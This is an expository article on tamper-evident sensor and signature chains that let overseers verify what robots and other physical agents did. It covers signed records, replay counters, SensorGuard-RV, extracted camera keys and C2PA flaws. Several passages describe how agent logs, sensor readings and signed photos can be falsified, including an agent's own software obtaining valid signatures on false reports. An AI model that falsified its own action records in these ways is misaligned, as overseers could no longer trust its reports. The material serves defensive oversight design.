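# Tamper-evident measurement chains for checking what autonomous agents did physically

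## What an overseer needs to establish about a physical action

A measurement chain is the series of steps, from sensing through signing, storing, handing over and judging, by which a physical event becomes a record that someone relies on. A chain is tamper-evident if interference with it leaves a trace that a later check can find. Engineers already design such chains for refrigerated cargo and nuclear material. Overseers also need them for autonomous agents that act physically, such as robots, vehicles and drones. An overseer is the supervisor, regulator, insurer or court that must judge what a machine did, and it usually wasn't present when the machine acted. Most of the available data come from the machine or its operator, who often has a stake in the verdict.

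*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning. Most of these are already data. A log can hold an exact copy of a program's command, and an overseer who doubts the log can often rerun the program or open the file it was supposed to change. But a log can record a physical action only through a sensor's reading of it.

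### The crate in bay B

Suppose a warehouse robot reports that it moved sealed crate 17 from bay A to bay B at 14:02. At about that time, a camera above bay B photographed a crate labeled 17, a scale in the bay's floor registered 212 kilograms, and encoders on the robot's wheels logged enough rotations to cover the distance between the bays.

Anyone who concludes that crate 17 moved from A to B is relying on readings from three instruments and on assumptions about the label, the floor and the seal, because no instrument recorded the move itself. The encoders measured wheel rotation, and wheels can slip. The scale measured a force that any object of the same weight would have produced. The camera showed only the visible sides of the crate, not its contents. The ground truth is what physically happened, as opposed to what the instruments recorded or the robot reported.

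Several links connect the event to a verdict. The crate presses on the scale's plate, and a sensor under the plate turns the force into a voltage. A converter turns the voltage into a number, using a calibration that a technician set months earlier. A small computer adds a device name and a time, producing a line such as "scale B, 212 kilograms, 14:02". If the scale can sign data, it signs that line. The line travels across the warehouse network to the operator's server, which stores it with the camera's images and the robot's log. After a complaint, one of the operator's employees picks out the files that seem relevant and gives them to the overseer, who compares them and decides whether crate 17 arrived.

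Each protection covers only what happens after it is applied. A signature computed at 14:02 preserves the number 212 exactly, even if an honest calibration error put it off by ten kilograms. *ChainGuards* (2026), a proposal for verifying sensor data, describes such data as inherently error-prone and lists outliers, missing values, bias, drift, noise and readings stuck at a constant or at zero. According to *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025), the flexibility that lets robots work in unstructured surroundings also creates new, hard-to-detect ways for a task to fail. The paper's system therefore includes a separate component, RobAuditor, which interprets the robot's execution traces, plans and runs checks on the task, and writes an audit trail.

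### Five questions about a record

An overseer who receives the line from the scale wants to know five things about it:

- Origin: which device made the record?
- Integrity: has anyone altered it since?
- Time and place: when and where did the device make it?
- Completeness: is anything missing?
- Truth: does it match what happened?

Cryptography helps in part with origin, integrity, time and place, and completeness. It does nothing for truth.

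Writers on sensor security make similar distinctions. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, defines the authenticity of sensor data as covering content, origin, time and location. Pennekamp, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Sensing in Supply Chains*, studied sensors that travel with goods between firms that do not trust one another, and they list completeness alongside authenticity and protection from tampering. They started from three ways to cheat: changing measurements, hiding them, and adding invented ones. Hiding is hard to prove because a gap in the data has many innocent explanations, such as a power cut, that a shipper can offer.

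In the shipment-monitoring designs, each sensor numbers its measurements so that a missing one leaves a gap. At the end of the trip, the sensor reports how many measurements it took, so deleting the last ones is also detectable. A dishonest party might still delete every trace of an inconvenient sensor, so the strictest design requires the shipper to register the shipment's sensors before they start measuring and puts a hash of that registration in storage the shipper cannot rewrite. In the warehouse, numbering would reveal that the scale's 14:01 reading is missing, but it would not reveal a second camera that the operator never declared.

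A signature alone does not establish time and place either. A signed time is the time the device's clock showed, and a signed location is whatever the positioning system or the installer supplied. If the warehouse camera's clock runs three minutes behind the scale's, the two records give different arrival times for the crate even though both devices worked. *ETA* (2026), which concerns AI agents that control robots, sets out the minimum evidence for each batch of real-robot runs, including the source of every timestamp, the synchronisation between images and robot state, the calibration date with its measured errors, and the firmware versions.

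Last, an overseer needs to establish that the reported values are true. Saito assumes tamper-evident sensors because the method checks the reported data and not the device's behaviour, so a compromised sensor could emit false values that are still cryptographically well-formed. A working sensor can also mislead. Pennekamp and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a shipper registers two sets of sensors, keeps one in a sheltered place and discards the set that recorded trouble. In the other, a shipper attaches the sensors to the goods only on arrival. Every signature would be valid in both cases because genuine sensors took the measurements, and neither shipper would need to break any code or steal a key. The remedies they suggest, such as comparison with nearby sensors and stronger physical links between sensor and product, lie mostly outside cryptography.

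Even genuine, fully documented readings may not establish a physical fact. A demonstration in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) replays a log in which a robot first reports a gauge as normal, with confidence 0.82, and then as abnormal, with confidence 0.77. The software keeps each reading's position, image path and sequence number, detects the contradiction and changes its recommendation from "monitor" to "verify". Its combined estimate is 0.516 for normal and 0.484 for abnormal, so an overseer knows where both readings came from but has learned almost nothing about whether the gauge is normal. The log has only two entries, and the demonstration tests how the software processes readings, not a robot's performance.

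At that point somebody has to go and look. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use, includes this step in its rules. According to its safeguards glossary, an anomaly in a seal or surveillance camera does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and is ultimately resolved by verifying the material itself. For crate 17, this means opening bay B and checking the crate, which can only be done before the next truck leaves.

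### Hashes, signatures, certificates and seals

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any practical length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. If the insurer noted the hash of the warehouse log on the afternoon of the move, and a clerk later changes 14:02 to 14:20, the hash of the edited log will not match the insurer's note.

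The check depends on the insurer's note, because computing a hash requires no secret and the clerk can hash the edited file too. *Traceable World State* (2026) calls its log for robotic systems "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" for this reason. An attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside checkpoint can compute a new log that is internally consistent. Detecting a complete replacement requires a trusted final hash, a signature, a remote timestamp or a checkpoint that somebody else kept.

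The laboratory robot in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) adds an entry to a ledger whenever its state changes. Each entry records who acted, what they did, when they did it, and SHA-256 hashes of the robot's complete state before and after. The hashes cover the state held in the robot's software, so if the software lists the wrong sample on the bench, the ledger preserves that error.

A digital signature ties a record to a key. The measuring device holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign a record *m*, it typically computes the hash *H(m)* and then the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*). Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*), which returns "valid" only if *s* fits both the key and the record. If someone changes 212 kilograms to 198 in a record signed by a scale, verification fails, and nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes without *sk*. A valid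 signature therefore shows that someone or something used the scale's key. Establishing that only the scale could have used it requires evidence about hardware and custody.

The overseer also needs to know which device the key belongs to, since anybody can generate a pair of keys and label it "scale B". A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. The scale's manufacturer might sign one that links the key to the serial number on the scale's housing. An overseer who trusts the manufacturer's key can then check the scale's records without any contact with the installer. If a thief later extracts the scale's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate by publicly declaring that the key should no longer be trusted.

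Signatures and hashes reveal changes but don't prevent them, and physical protections can also do one without the other. Tamper-resistant means that interference is difficult, and tamper-evident means that it leaves a detectable trace. A heavy lock on crate 17 resists opening, but someone with a copied key can open and close it without leaving a trace. A numbered foil strip across the lid offers almost no resistance, but it tears when the crate is opened. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, defines the term by an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe, and adds that engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration. Smith also gives security seals as an example that is often easy to defeat.

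A seal is useful only if someone inspects both the seal and the container it closes. The IAEA treats a sealing system as the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself, and an inspector must examine all three. An intact strip on the lid of crate 17 proves little about whether the crate was opened if nobody checked the hinges.

The cryptography in a measurement chain depends on mathematical problems being too hard to solve quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no system in production. In December, a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, describes no immediate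 threat to the public, and excludes the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, from the affected cryptography. According to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the US National Security Agency did not specify the affected systems either. An overseer therefore cannot yet tell whether an older sensor's signature scheme is affected.

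This is a practical problem for equipment with a long working life. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A floor scale can stay in a warehouse for many years. If its signing algorithm is fixed in hardware and is broken during that time, a forger could produce new records with old dates, which would also make the scale's genuine records less valuable as evidence.

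### Who could falsify the record

An outsider, such as a thief or a competitor, can reach the network and perhaps the loading dock. The outsider can change, delay, drop or repeat messages on the network, and can try to spoof a sensor near the dock by feeding it false input. Signatures work best against the network attacks. Pennekamp and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all messages and all ordinary software on a device, and their design still exposes altered and repeated measurements as long as the keys stay secret. They treat cloud and database companies as milder opponents that may collude with a customer but avoid anything that could damage their reputations.

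The operator is much harder to guard against. It owns the robot, the server and usually the camera and the scale, and it decides where to put them and which files to hand over. If the signing key is on the operator's server, a signature doesn't protect against the operator. Secure hardware can keep a key from the device's owner, though physical attacks have extracted keys from some of this hardware. The operator also has the most obvious motive to tamper, which is why disputes over operators' crash records so often concern who held the data.

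*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own log to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes. The log may be careful, honest and even tamper-evident, but trusting it still depends on trusting the operator's own system. The manufacturer seals an aircraft's flight recorder, and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes keeping both, with the logbook recording who authorised what and the sealed recorder providing assurance about the platform that wrote the logbook.

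The comparison works only where the manufacturer has no stake in the outcome. The manufacturer of a warehouse robot wrote its firmware, probably installed its keys and issued its certificates, and may be able to send it updates. It could make every unit produce false readings with valid signatures. If crate 17 fell because of a faulty gripper, the manufacturer's interests conflict with the overseer's at least as much as the operator's do. But the manufacturer normally has no access to the floor scale or the camera if other companies made them.

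The agent's own software, which plans the robot's movements and writes the report, can access whatever its permissions allow, including the status message, the local log and often the service that signs them. Through that service, it can get a valid signature on a false statement without reading the private key. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a program that marks a crate as delivered when the planned route ends, rather than when the crate is on the floor, will report a delivery even if the robot drops the crate halfway. The program can't access the scale and the camera if they run on separate systems with separate keys.

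The IAEA relies on that kind of separation when it works inside plants that other parties run. It uses tamper-indicating instruments and requires assurance that data come from the instrument they are attributed to. At some facilities, a system automatically compares the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment detects, and notifies the operator when a step that is often irreversible, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut, may go ahead. The agency also shares some equipment with operators, under arrangements that must preserve the independence of its conclusions. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the agency can no longer authenticate the information from that equipment or base conclusions on it. An insurer could copy the arrangement by owning the scale in bay B and holding its keys, though the operator would still decide what is placed on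 the scale.

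## Signing a measurement at the sensor

If the insurer owns the scale in bay B, it can choose one that signs its own readings. How useful the signature is then depends on where the readings are signed.

### From the plate to the file

The transducer under the scale's plate is usually a strain gauge, a foil strip whose resistance changes slightly when a load bends the metal under it. The converter behind it outputs a raw number, say 42,400 for crate 17. A driver, the program that operates the sensor, runs on a small processor and reads this number over a bus, a set of wires between chips. The driver divides the number by a calibration factor of 200 to get 212 kilograms. An application adds the device's name and the time, then sends the line to the program that signs it.

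If the signing program runs on the operator's server, a false weight introduced on the bus, in the driver, in the application or on the network will get a valid signature. If the application signs instead, a false weight introduced on the network won't get one, and if the driver signs, neither will one introduced in the application. If the sensor signs right behind the converter, only a false weight from the plate, the gauge or the converter will get a valid signature. The mathematical check gives the same result in every case, so an overseer can't tell from a signature how much of the path it covers and has to learn that from the device's certificate or documentation.

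Researchers have found weaknesses all along this path. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites several. SMASheD, a 2016 study, showed that malicious Android applications could read and inject sensor data that other applications relied on. ConfuSense, a 2025 study of drones, disrupted the measurements available to the flight controller by changing the sensors' operating modes and sampling rates. In August 2026, Bosch disclosed a flaw in its sensor software that could let a malformed reply from a counterfeit or compromised sensor corrupt measurements in the host's memory. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found on a real robot arm that authenticated telemetry can still be false if someone alters it before the protection takes effect.

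These findings favour signing as early as possible, but early signing makes later processing harder. If a scale signs the converter's raw output, say 42,400, the overseer must get the calibration factor from somebody to convert it to a weight. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* that cropping a signed photo invalidates its signature, and that a checker cannot distinguish the crop from malicious tampering. Whoever processes a signed reading must therefore keep the original or use software that the overseer has some reason to trust.

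### The signed record

Designs differ in layout, but a full record has six parts. For the *n*-th reading *x*, the device assembles *m* = (*d*, *c*, *t*, *H(x)*, *H(r*ₙ₋₁*)*), computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*), and stores *r*ₙ = (*m*, *s*) with the reading.

| Field | Example for crate 17 | Interference that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity, *d* | Scale B, with its serial number | Passing off another scale's record as scale B's |
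| Counter, *c* | 88,213 | Reusing an old record, or leaving one out |
| Time, *t* | 14:02:07 | Presenting a record as newer or older than it is |
| Hash of the reading, *H(x)* | Fingerprint of "212 kilograms" | Changing the weight |
| Link, *H(r*ₙ₋₁*)* | Fingerprint of record 88,212 | Removing or replacing an earlier record |
| Signature, *s* | Made with scale B's private key | Changing any field above, or inventing a record without the key |

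The counter is mainly for detecting replay, the reuse of a genuine record. Suppose crate 17 weighed 212 kilograms on Monday, and on Tuesday the robot drops it and spills part of the contents. The operator could submit Monday's record again, and its signature would still be valid because the record is unchanged. A receiver that stores the highest counter it has accepted, *c*ₘₐₓ, and accepts a new record only if *c* > *c*ₘₐₓ will reject the copy. An overseer who receives the whole file months later can look for repeated counters.

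The rule fails if the counter returns to zero whenever the scale loses power. The receiver would then have to reject every new record or lower *c*ₘₐₓ, which would make the old records acceptable again. A device needs either a counter that keeps its value through a power cut or a fresh random value for each restart.

A counter shows the order of readings but not their age. If the operator holds back a record for a day and no later one arrives in the meantime, the counter will still look right. The time field would reveal the delay, but a secure clock in every sensor is difficult to build. *Trusted sensors*, a Microsoft patent (Saroiu and Wolman, 2014), describes an alternative in which all the sensors in a device draw their counter values from one shared, protected counter. The device takes a signed reading from its satellite positioning receiver, which includes the time, then the measurement,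 then a second satellite reading. If these carry the counters 881, 882 and 883, and the satellite times are 14:01:50 and 14:02:20, the measurement must fall within those thirty seconds, although the sensor that took it has no clock. The verifier also checks that the same security chip signed all three counters and that the sensors belong to the same device. Satellite signals are hard to receive indoors, so in a warehouse the two satellite readings might be hours apart, with only the device's ordinary clock to time events between them.

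Storing a hash in place of a large reading keeps the record small. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, puts a SHA-256 hash of the pixels in a public record and leaves the picture with its owner. The record also has a field for a parent hash, which links a cropped or edited image to its original rather than to the previous photograph taken. The hash hides a photograph well because nobody can guess all its pixels, but it would not hide a weight. A scale that reads up to 2,000 kilograms in whole kilograms has only 2,001 possible readings, so anyone can hash them all and find the one that matches.

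Liu and colleagues argue for signing one more field, the sensor's settings. Some satellite receivers have a simulation mode that outputs false positions, and a signature over the position alone would still be valid in that mode. Liu and colleagues' design for a trusted camera puts the exposure, flash mode and other settings under the same signature as the image. On a scale, the equivalent setting is the tare, the weight it subtracts for a pallet or container. An overseer can't interpret a signed reading of 212 kilograms without knowing whether the tare was zero or 40.

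All these fields make each message longer. In *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, Dua, Bulusu and colleagues (2009) used ten-byte readings, with two bytes for temperature and eight for position. Each message also carried a sequence number, a 20-byte hash and a 256-byte signature. Because the signature always covers a hash of fixed size, signing a hundred readings together takes as much energy as signing one. Batching is less secure, however, because the first reading stays unsigned until the last one arrives. Newer signature schemes add less data, and the camera signature in *The Birthmark Standard* takes 64 bytes.

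### Tags that only a key holder can check

A message authentication code, usually called a tag, protects a reading with less computation than a digital signature. The sender and the receiver share one secret key *k*. The sender computes *T* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends it with the record *m*. The receiver computes MAC(*k*, *m*) again and compares the result with *T*. Without *k*, nobody can feasibly find a tag that fits an altered record.

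Checking a shared-key tag requires the same key as making one, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Suppose scale B and the insurer share *k*, and the scale reports 198 kilograms. The insurer knows that it didn't make the tag itself, so it can be confident that the scale did, as long as the key hasn't leaked. But it can't prove this to a court. The operator can say that the insurer could have typed in 198 and computed a valid tag, and the court can't rule that out mathematically. Giving the court the key would let it repeat the calculation but wouldn't show who made the tag. With a signature, the insurer holds only the public key, which can't be used to forge signatures, and the court can run the same check as the insurer.

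Many sensor designs use tags anyway, because they are meant mainly to protect data moving between chips. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains this for cameras. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for connections inside devices, has published security specifications intended mainly for cars. These specifications use tags to let the car's computer verify that images came unaltered from its own cameras, but they give outsiders no way to verify the computer's output.

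Saroiu and Wolman consider it partly a drawback that anyone can check a signature, because an application that receives a signed location can keep it and prove to others where the phone's owner was. They suggest protocols in which the owner proves possession of a valid signature without handing it over. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which one such protocol added about 900 milliseconds per reading on a 1 GHz processor. Such a protocol would protect a commuter's privacy, but it would not give an insurer the evidence it needs to pass on to a court.

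### From security chips to signing sensors

The early designs relied on the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and can sign statements about the software a machine has started. In 2009 no compact mobile device on the market contained one, so Dua and colleagues mounted a TPM on a separate sensor board and connected it to a Nokia tablet by Bluetooth. The tablet could request readings, but installing software on the board required a physical connection. Signing 100 bytes took 1.92 seconds. Dua and colleagues had not yet implemented the check on the board's own software, and they noted that their system did not address faked events or sensors that were damaged or switched off.

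*Toward trustworthy mobile sensing* (Gilbert, Cox and colleagues, 2010) aims to protect both the data and the device's owner. A signing service outside the device gives no assurance about the values the device's hardware produced. Having the sensor sign its raw output provides that assurance, but leaves the owner no secure way to reduce the detail, for example by reporting a district instead of a street. According to *Establishing Mutually Trusted Channels for Remote Sensing Devices with Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), Gilbert and colleagues proposed using a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that keeps several systems on one machine apart, to isolate the sensor drivers and processing programs from the user's applications. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) then signs each measurement together with a fingerprint of the sensing software.

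Saroiu and Wolman's *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* described two alternatives in the same year. The first also uses a hypervisor. A small system that the user cannot reach reads the sensor and the clock, has the TPM sign both readings, and passes the result to the user's applications. This design needs no hardware beyond the TPM, but anyone who compromises the hypervisor can get false readings signed. The second puts the signing circuit into each sensor, so the signature no longer depends on the device's software. Each sensor needs its own key and enough computing power to sign with it. A remote service must also register each device's sensors, and it may register the wrong keys if an attacker already controls the device at that point.

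Liu and colleagues considered signing inside the sensor more secure, because it leaves far less software to trust, but they chose software isolation because sensors sell at low margins and a signing circuit would add to the price. They built working versions for laptop and phone processors, each with a satellite receiver as the only sensor. According to Shepherd and colleagues, no unified system based on the trusted platform module (TPM) had become a deployable product by 2017. A TPM can sign a reading, but it can't filter or compress one, and a compromised driver can intercept the data before the TPM receives them. Shepherd and colleagues turned to the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the main processor that can run filtering and compression programs and, in some versions, communicate with sensors directly.

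Signing inside the sensor has since reached a phone. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes Apple Reference Image, in which the camera sensor generates its own key pair during manufacturing and signs each digitised frame. According to Apple, the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple's servers later apply the colour correction and compression that make the frame viewable. If the phone did this before signing, compromised software on it could alter the image first. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) proposes encrypting the image in the pixels themselves, on the grounds that raw values otherwise cross several internal connections before they reach any encryption circuit. This mainly keeps the image secret, so a court would still need a signature.

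Reading a sensor through protected software works only if nothing else can control the sensor at the same time. Noori and Shepherd cite a flaw in Qualcomm's TEE that let one trusted application read data from a sensor bus that another had opened. *Cerisier* (2026) presents a method for proving properties of programs that attest to one another. It includes a small example in which the reading program makes sure it has exclusive access before setting up the sensor. The example is a mathematical model in which a memory location represents the sensor.

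### SensorGuard-RV

Noori and Shepherd enforce exclusive access in hardware. They built SensorGuard-RV around an ADXL362 accelerometer and a small processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set and runs at 100 MHz on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. An accelerometer measures changes in motion, so one in a robot's gripper might record the jolt when crate 17 falls.

When the system starts, trusted firmware sets the sensor's range and sampling rate. It then flips a one-way switch that gives a fixed hardware controller sole control of the sensor until the next reset. Software can still request a reading, but it can't send the sensor any commands. The switch also disconnects the incoming wire of the processor's ordinary sensor port so that a program can't listen in while the controller fetches the reading. A program that reads the port gets zeros.

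The controller reads four bytes, two for each of two axes, and encrypts them with Ascon-128a before any software can read them. The cipher also produces a tag. The software receives a 24-byte packet *P* = (*s*, *C*, *T*), made up of a 4-byte sequence number *s*, the 4-byte encrypted reading *C* and the 16-byte tag *T*. The packet then passes through ordinary memory, where an attacker may copy, alter or delete it. A new processor instruction checks the tag with a key that no software can read, and writes the decrypted reading into a processor register only if the tag is valid.

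To reject replays, the processor stores the last sequence number it accepted and accepts only higher ones. To handle restarts, the hardware also draws a new 96-bit random number *E* each time the controller takes over the sensor. It encrypts every reading with the nonce *N* = *E* ‖ *s*, which is *E* followed by the sequence number *s*. A packet from before a restart used a different *E*, so its tag no longer matches. Raising the sequence number on an old packet also fails, because that changes *N*. Noori and Shepherd checked on the chip that the instruction rejects altered tags and incomplete packets. Their argument that it rejects replays rests on the design, which they have not formally verified.

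A reading takes 5,191 clock cycles, or 51.9 microseconds, from the accepted request to the verified value. Fetching it from the sensor accounts for 4,901 of those cycles, and encryption and decryption together for only 30. In a run of 10,000 readings, the system handled 19,015 a second, 5.3 percent more than the same processor with an ordinary software driver. This is probably because a dedicated controller fetches the bytes faster than software does, though Noori and Shepherd didn't test the controller without the encryption. The accelerometer produces only 100 new measurements a second, so 19,015 is the capacity of the protected path. At full speed, about 190 packets in a row would carry the same measurement under different valid sequence numbers, because the sequence number counts requests.

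Power use is the larger drawback. The design software's estimate for the whole system rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts, though Noori and Shepherd have not measured it on the board. The extra quarter of a watt would matter for a sensor that has to travel with a crate for weeks on a small battery, but hardly for a robot with a large one.

The threat model excludes physical attacks on the sensor or the board, a compromised FPGA configuration, leaks through side channels such as timing, induced faults, key extraction, and manipulation of the quantity being measured. An attacker can also stop readings from arriving. The wire from the accelerometer to the controller carries unprotected data, and the design assumes that nobody tampers with it. The design also assumes trustworthy firmware at the processor's highest privilege level. This is a serious limit for an overseer, because the threat model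 doesn't cover an operator who can replace that firmware.

The packet also lacks the authenticated device identity, time and sensor settings that a signed record needs, and it has a tag instead of a signature. Only the chip that made the tag can check it. SensorGuard-RV therefore gives the robot's own control program a reading that other software couldn't have forged. For the insurer to check the reading, a program on the robot would still have to sign the decrypted reading, and the insurer would have to trust that program.

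### The link between image sensor and chip

Signing Right Away starts with the kind of wire that SensorGuard-RV assumes is secure. In most phones and cameras, pixels travel from the image sensor to the main chip over a standard connection called MIPI CSI-2, which in its basic form neither encrypts nor authenticates them. According to Jang, openly sold hardware can feed fake video into that connection. A device that signs its recordings would then sign the fake video with its genuine key.

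In Jang's design, the sensor and the chip first authenticate each other, so the chip will refuse data from a substitute sensor. The sensor then encrypts the image data and adds a tag and a number that never repeats, which let the chip reject frames that were altered or replayed on the way from the sensor. The frame stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE. Software there checks the tag, converts the image into an ordinary format and signs it with the device's private key, so that people outside the device can verify it. The signature follows C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of an image's origin and edits.

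Unlike SensorGuard-RV, this design protects the wire, but it relies on more software. The TEE does both the conversion and the signing, so a flaw in its software could put a valid signature on a false image. Even if every part works as intended, a camera pointed at a screen would sign a faithful picture of the screen, so Jang goes too far in calling the result an unbreakable chain of trust from the moment light reaches the sensor.

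Jang's prototype covers only a small part of the design. It connected a Sony camera module to an FPGA, which computed the tags, and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that received them. The Raspberry Pi's camera port did not support the data types meant for such extra data, so Jang sent each tag in a packet labelled as an image format that the system wasn't using. Computing the tag for one frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles. At 30 frames a second, that requires about 300 million cycles a second, more than the circuit could run. Each pixel took only about four cycles, but a frame has more than two million pixels. SensorGuard-RV, by comparison, protects four bytes at a time.

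In Jang's test, an FPGA circuit was too slow to authenticate high-resolution video in real time. Jang concludes that general-purpose FPGAs can't do this, but the test covered only that circuit, and a design that processes several parts of a frame in parallel might be faster. The prototype had no TEE and produced no signed files. Jang now plans to use the encryption circuits and TEEs that phone chips already contain.

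## Signed photographs and their failures since 2010

Signed sensor data has had its longest public test in cameras. News agencies, police forces and insurers had reasons to want pictures whose origin could be proved, and anyone who doubted such pictures could buy the same camera and study it. Since 2010, researchers and photographers have extracted signing keys from cameras, made a camera sign an image it had not captured, and found checking programs that still accepted a certificate after its issuer had revoked it. The same failures could occur in a robot's camera, and each needs a different remedy.

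### The keys inside Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon's Original Data Security system attached verification data to each picture so that a customer could later check whether anyone had altered it. Canon promised that the system could also verify the time and place of capture. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the Associated Press used the system to enforce its rules on photo manipulation. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) certified the system in August 2007 at EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels in an international scheme for evaluating security products.

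On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft, a Moscow forensic software company, announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to authenticate altered pictures. Canon's own verification kit accepted the fakes, one of which showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon. Computerworld reported that ElcomSoft's analyst, Dmitry Sklyarov, had obtained keys from ten camera models. In the second version of Canon's system, all cameras of a given model shared one 256-bit key.

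Canon used that key to compute a message authentication code, which only someone with the key can check. Customers needed a smart card to verify a picture, presumably because the card could hold the key without revealing it to them. Canon also stored the key in the cameras but protected it poorly there.

Nikon chose digital signatures, so its checking software needed only a public key. Katalov (2011) explains in *Nikon Image Authentication System* that the camera hashed the image and its metadata separately and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit private key. ElcomSoft could extract that key from a camera, so it did not have to break the cryptography. Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, lists nine affected models and writes that the key's compromise invalidated the signatures of every model then on sale with the feature.

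A leaked key does so much damage because a verifier can't tell whether the camera or a forger used it. As with a broken signing algorithm, older pictures also become suspect, because a forger can backdate new ones. Katalov adds that others might have extracted the key earlier without telling anyone. A genuine old picture keeps its value as evidence only if something separate, such as a hash that an independent party recorded at the time, shows that it existed before the leak.

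A leaked key discredits only one camera if each camera has its own key, but it discredits every camera of a model if they all share one. The manufacturer can't revoke a shared key without also rejecting every honest owner's pictures.

Neither company repaired the affected cameras, as far as the public record shows. Katalov reports that ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan and received only standard advice to ask a dealer. Canon conceded in an undated notice, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, that its kits could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. IPA revoked the system's certificate on 1 July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement.

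Each robot's camera needs its own key, but that may not be enough. Separate keys would prevent someone from using one camera's key to forge pictures from another, such as the insurer's camera in bay B. But an operator who wants to forge pictures from its own robot needs only that robot's key, and it can spend as long as it likes extracting the key from the camera. Sklyarov suggested that Canon's future models compute their tags in a separate security processor that never exposes the key. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a later Canon prototype for Reuters that keeps a factory-programmed key in secure hardware, so the key is only as secure as that hardware.

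### How a C2PA record works

The Reuters prototype writes its records in the format of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. This is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and people use its name for the standard as well. By provenance, C2PA (2025) means the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. If the camera above bay B followed the standard, it would record its picture of crate 17 in roughly these steps:

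1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which device took it, when, and whether it is an original or an edit.
2. It binds the assertions to the picture by hashing the image file and storing the hash in an assertion. The hash may leave out part of the file, called the exclusion range.
3. It lists the hashes of the assertions in a claim, *c*, and signs the claim: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(c)*).
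4. It adds its certificate.
5. It may send a hash of *s* to a timestamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the time.
6. It packs all of this into a manifest, a block of data that travels with the picture.

A validator is a program that checks the manifest. In an early version of the C2PA specification, the validator finds the current manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp, the certificate's revocation status, the assertions, any earlier pictures that went into this one, and finally the image itself. Cropping a signed photo breaks its signature. Manifests partly solve this problem because they can refer to earlier pictures, so an editor who crops a photo can sign a new manifest that points back to the original.

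According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), C2PA offers two security guarantees. A validator should detect both tampering with the manifest's claims and changes to the picture outside the exclusion range. Neither guarantee covers whether the assertions are true, a limit that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also notes.

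### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera with firmware 2.00 on 27 August 2025. Nikon said owners could request a certificate through its online service and load it onto the camera. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two of these cameras, found that the one with a certificate could use an image from the one without when combining exposures. It then signed the result as its own picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* notes that Horshack did not break the camera's cryptography.

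Horshack later got the camera to sign a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. This did not require photographing a screen, which Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to detect by checking that the subject has depth.

The private key never left the camera, so better key storage would not have helped. The fault was in the firmware, which signed an image without checking where it came from. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned images when combining exposures, and Horshack suggested that it never sign combined exposures. Signing in the sensor, as Apple does for its reference images, would also have prevented this forgery.

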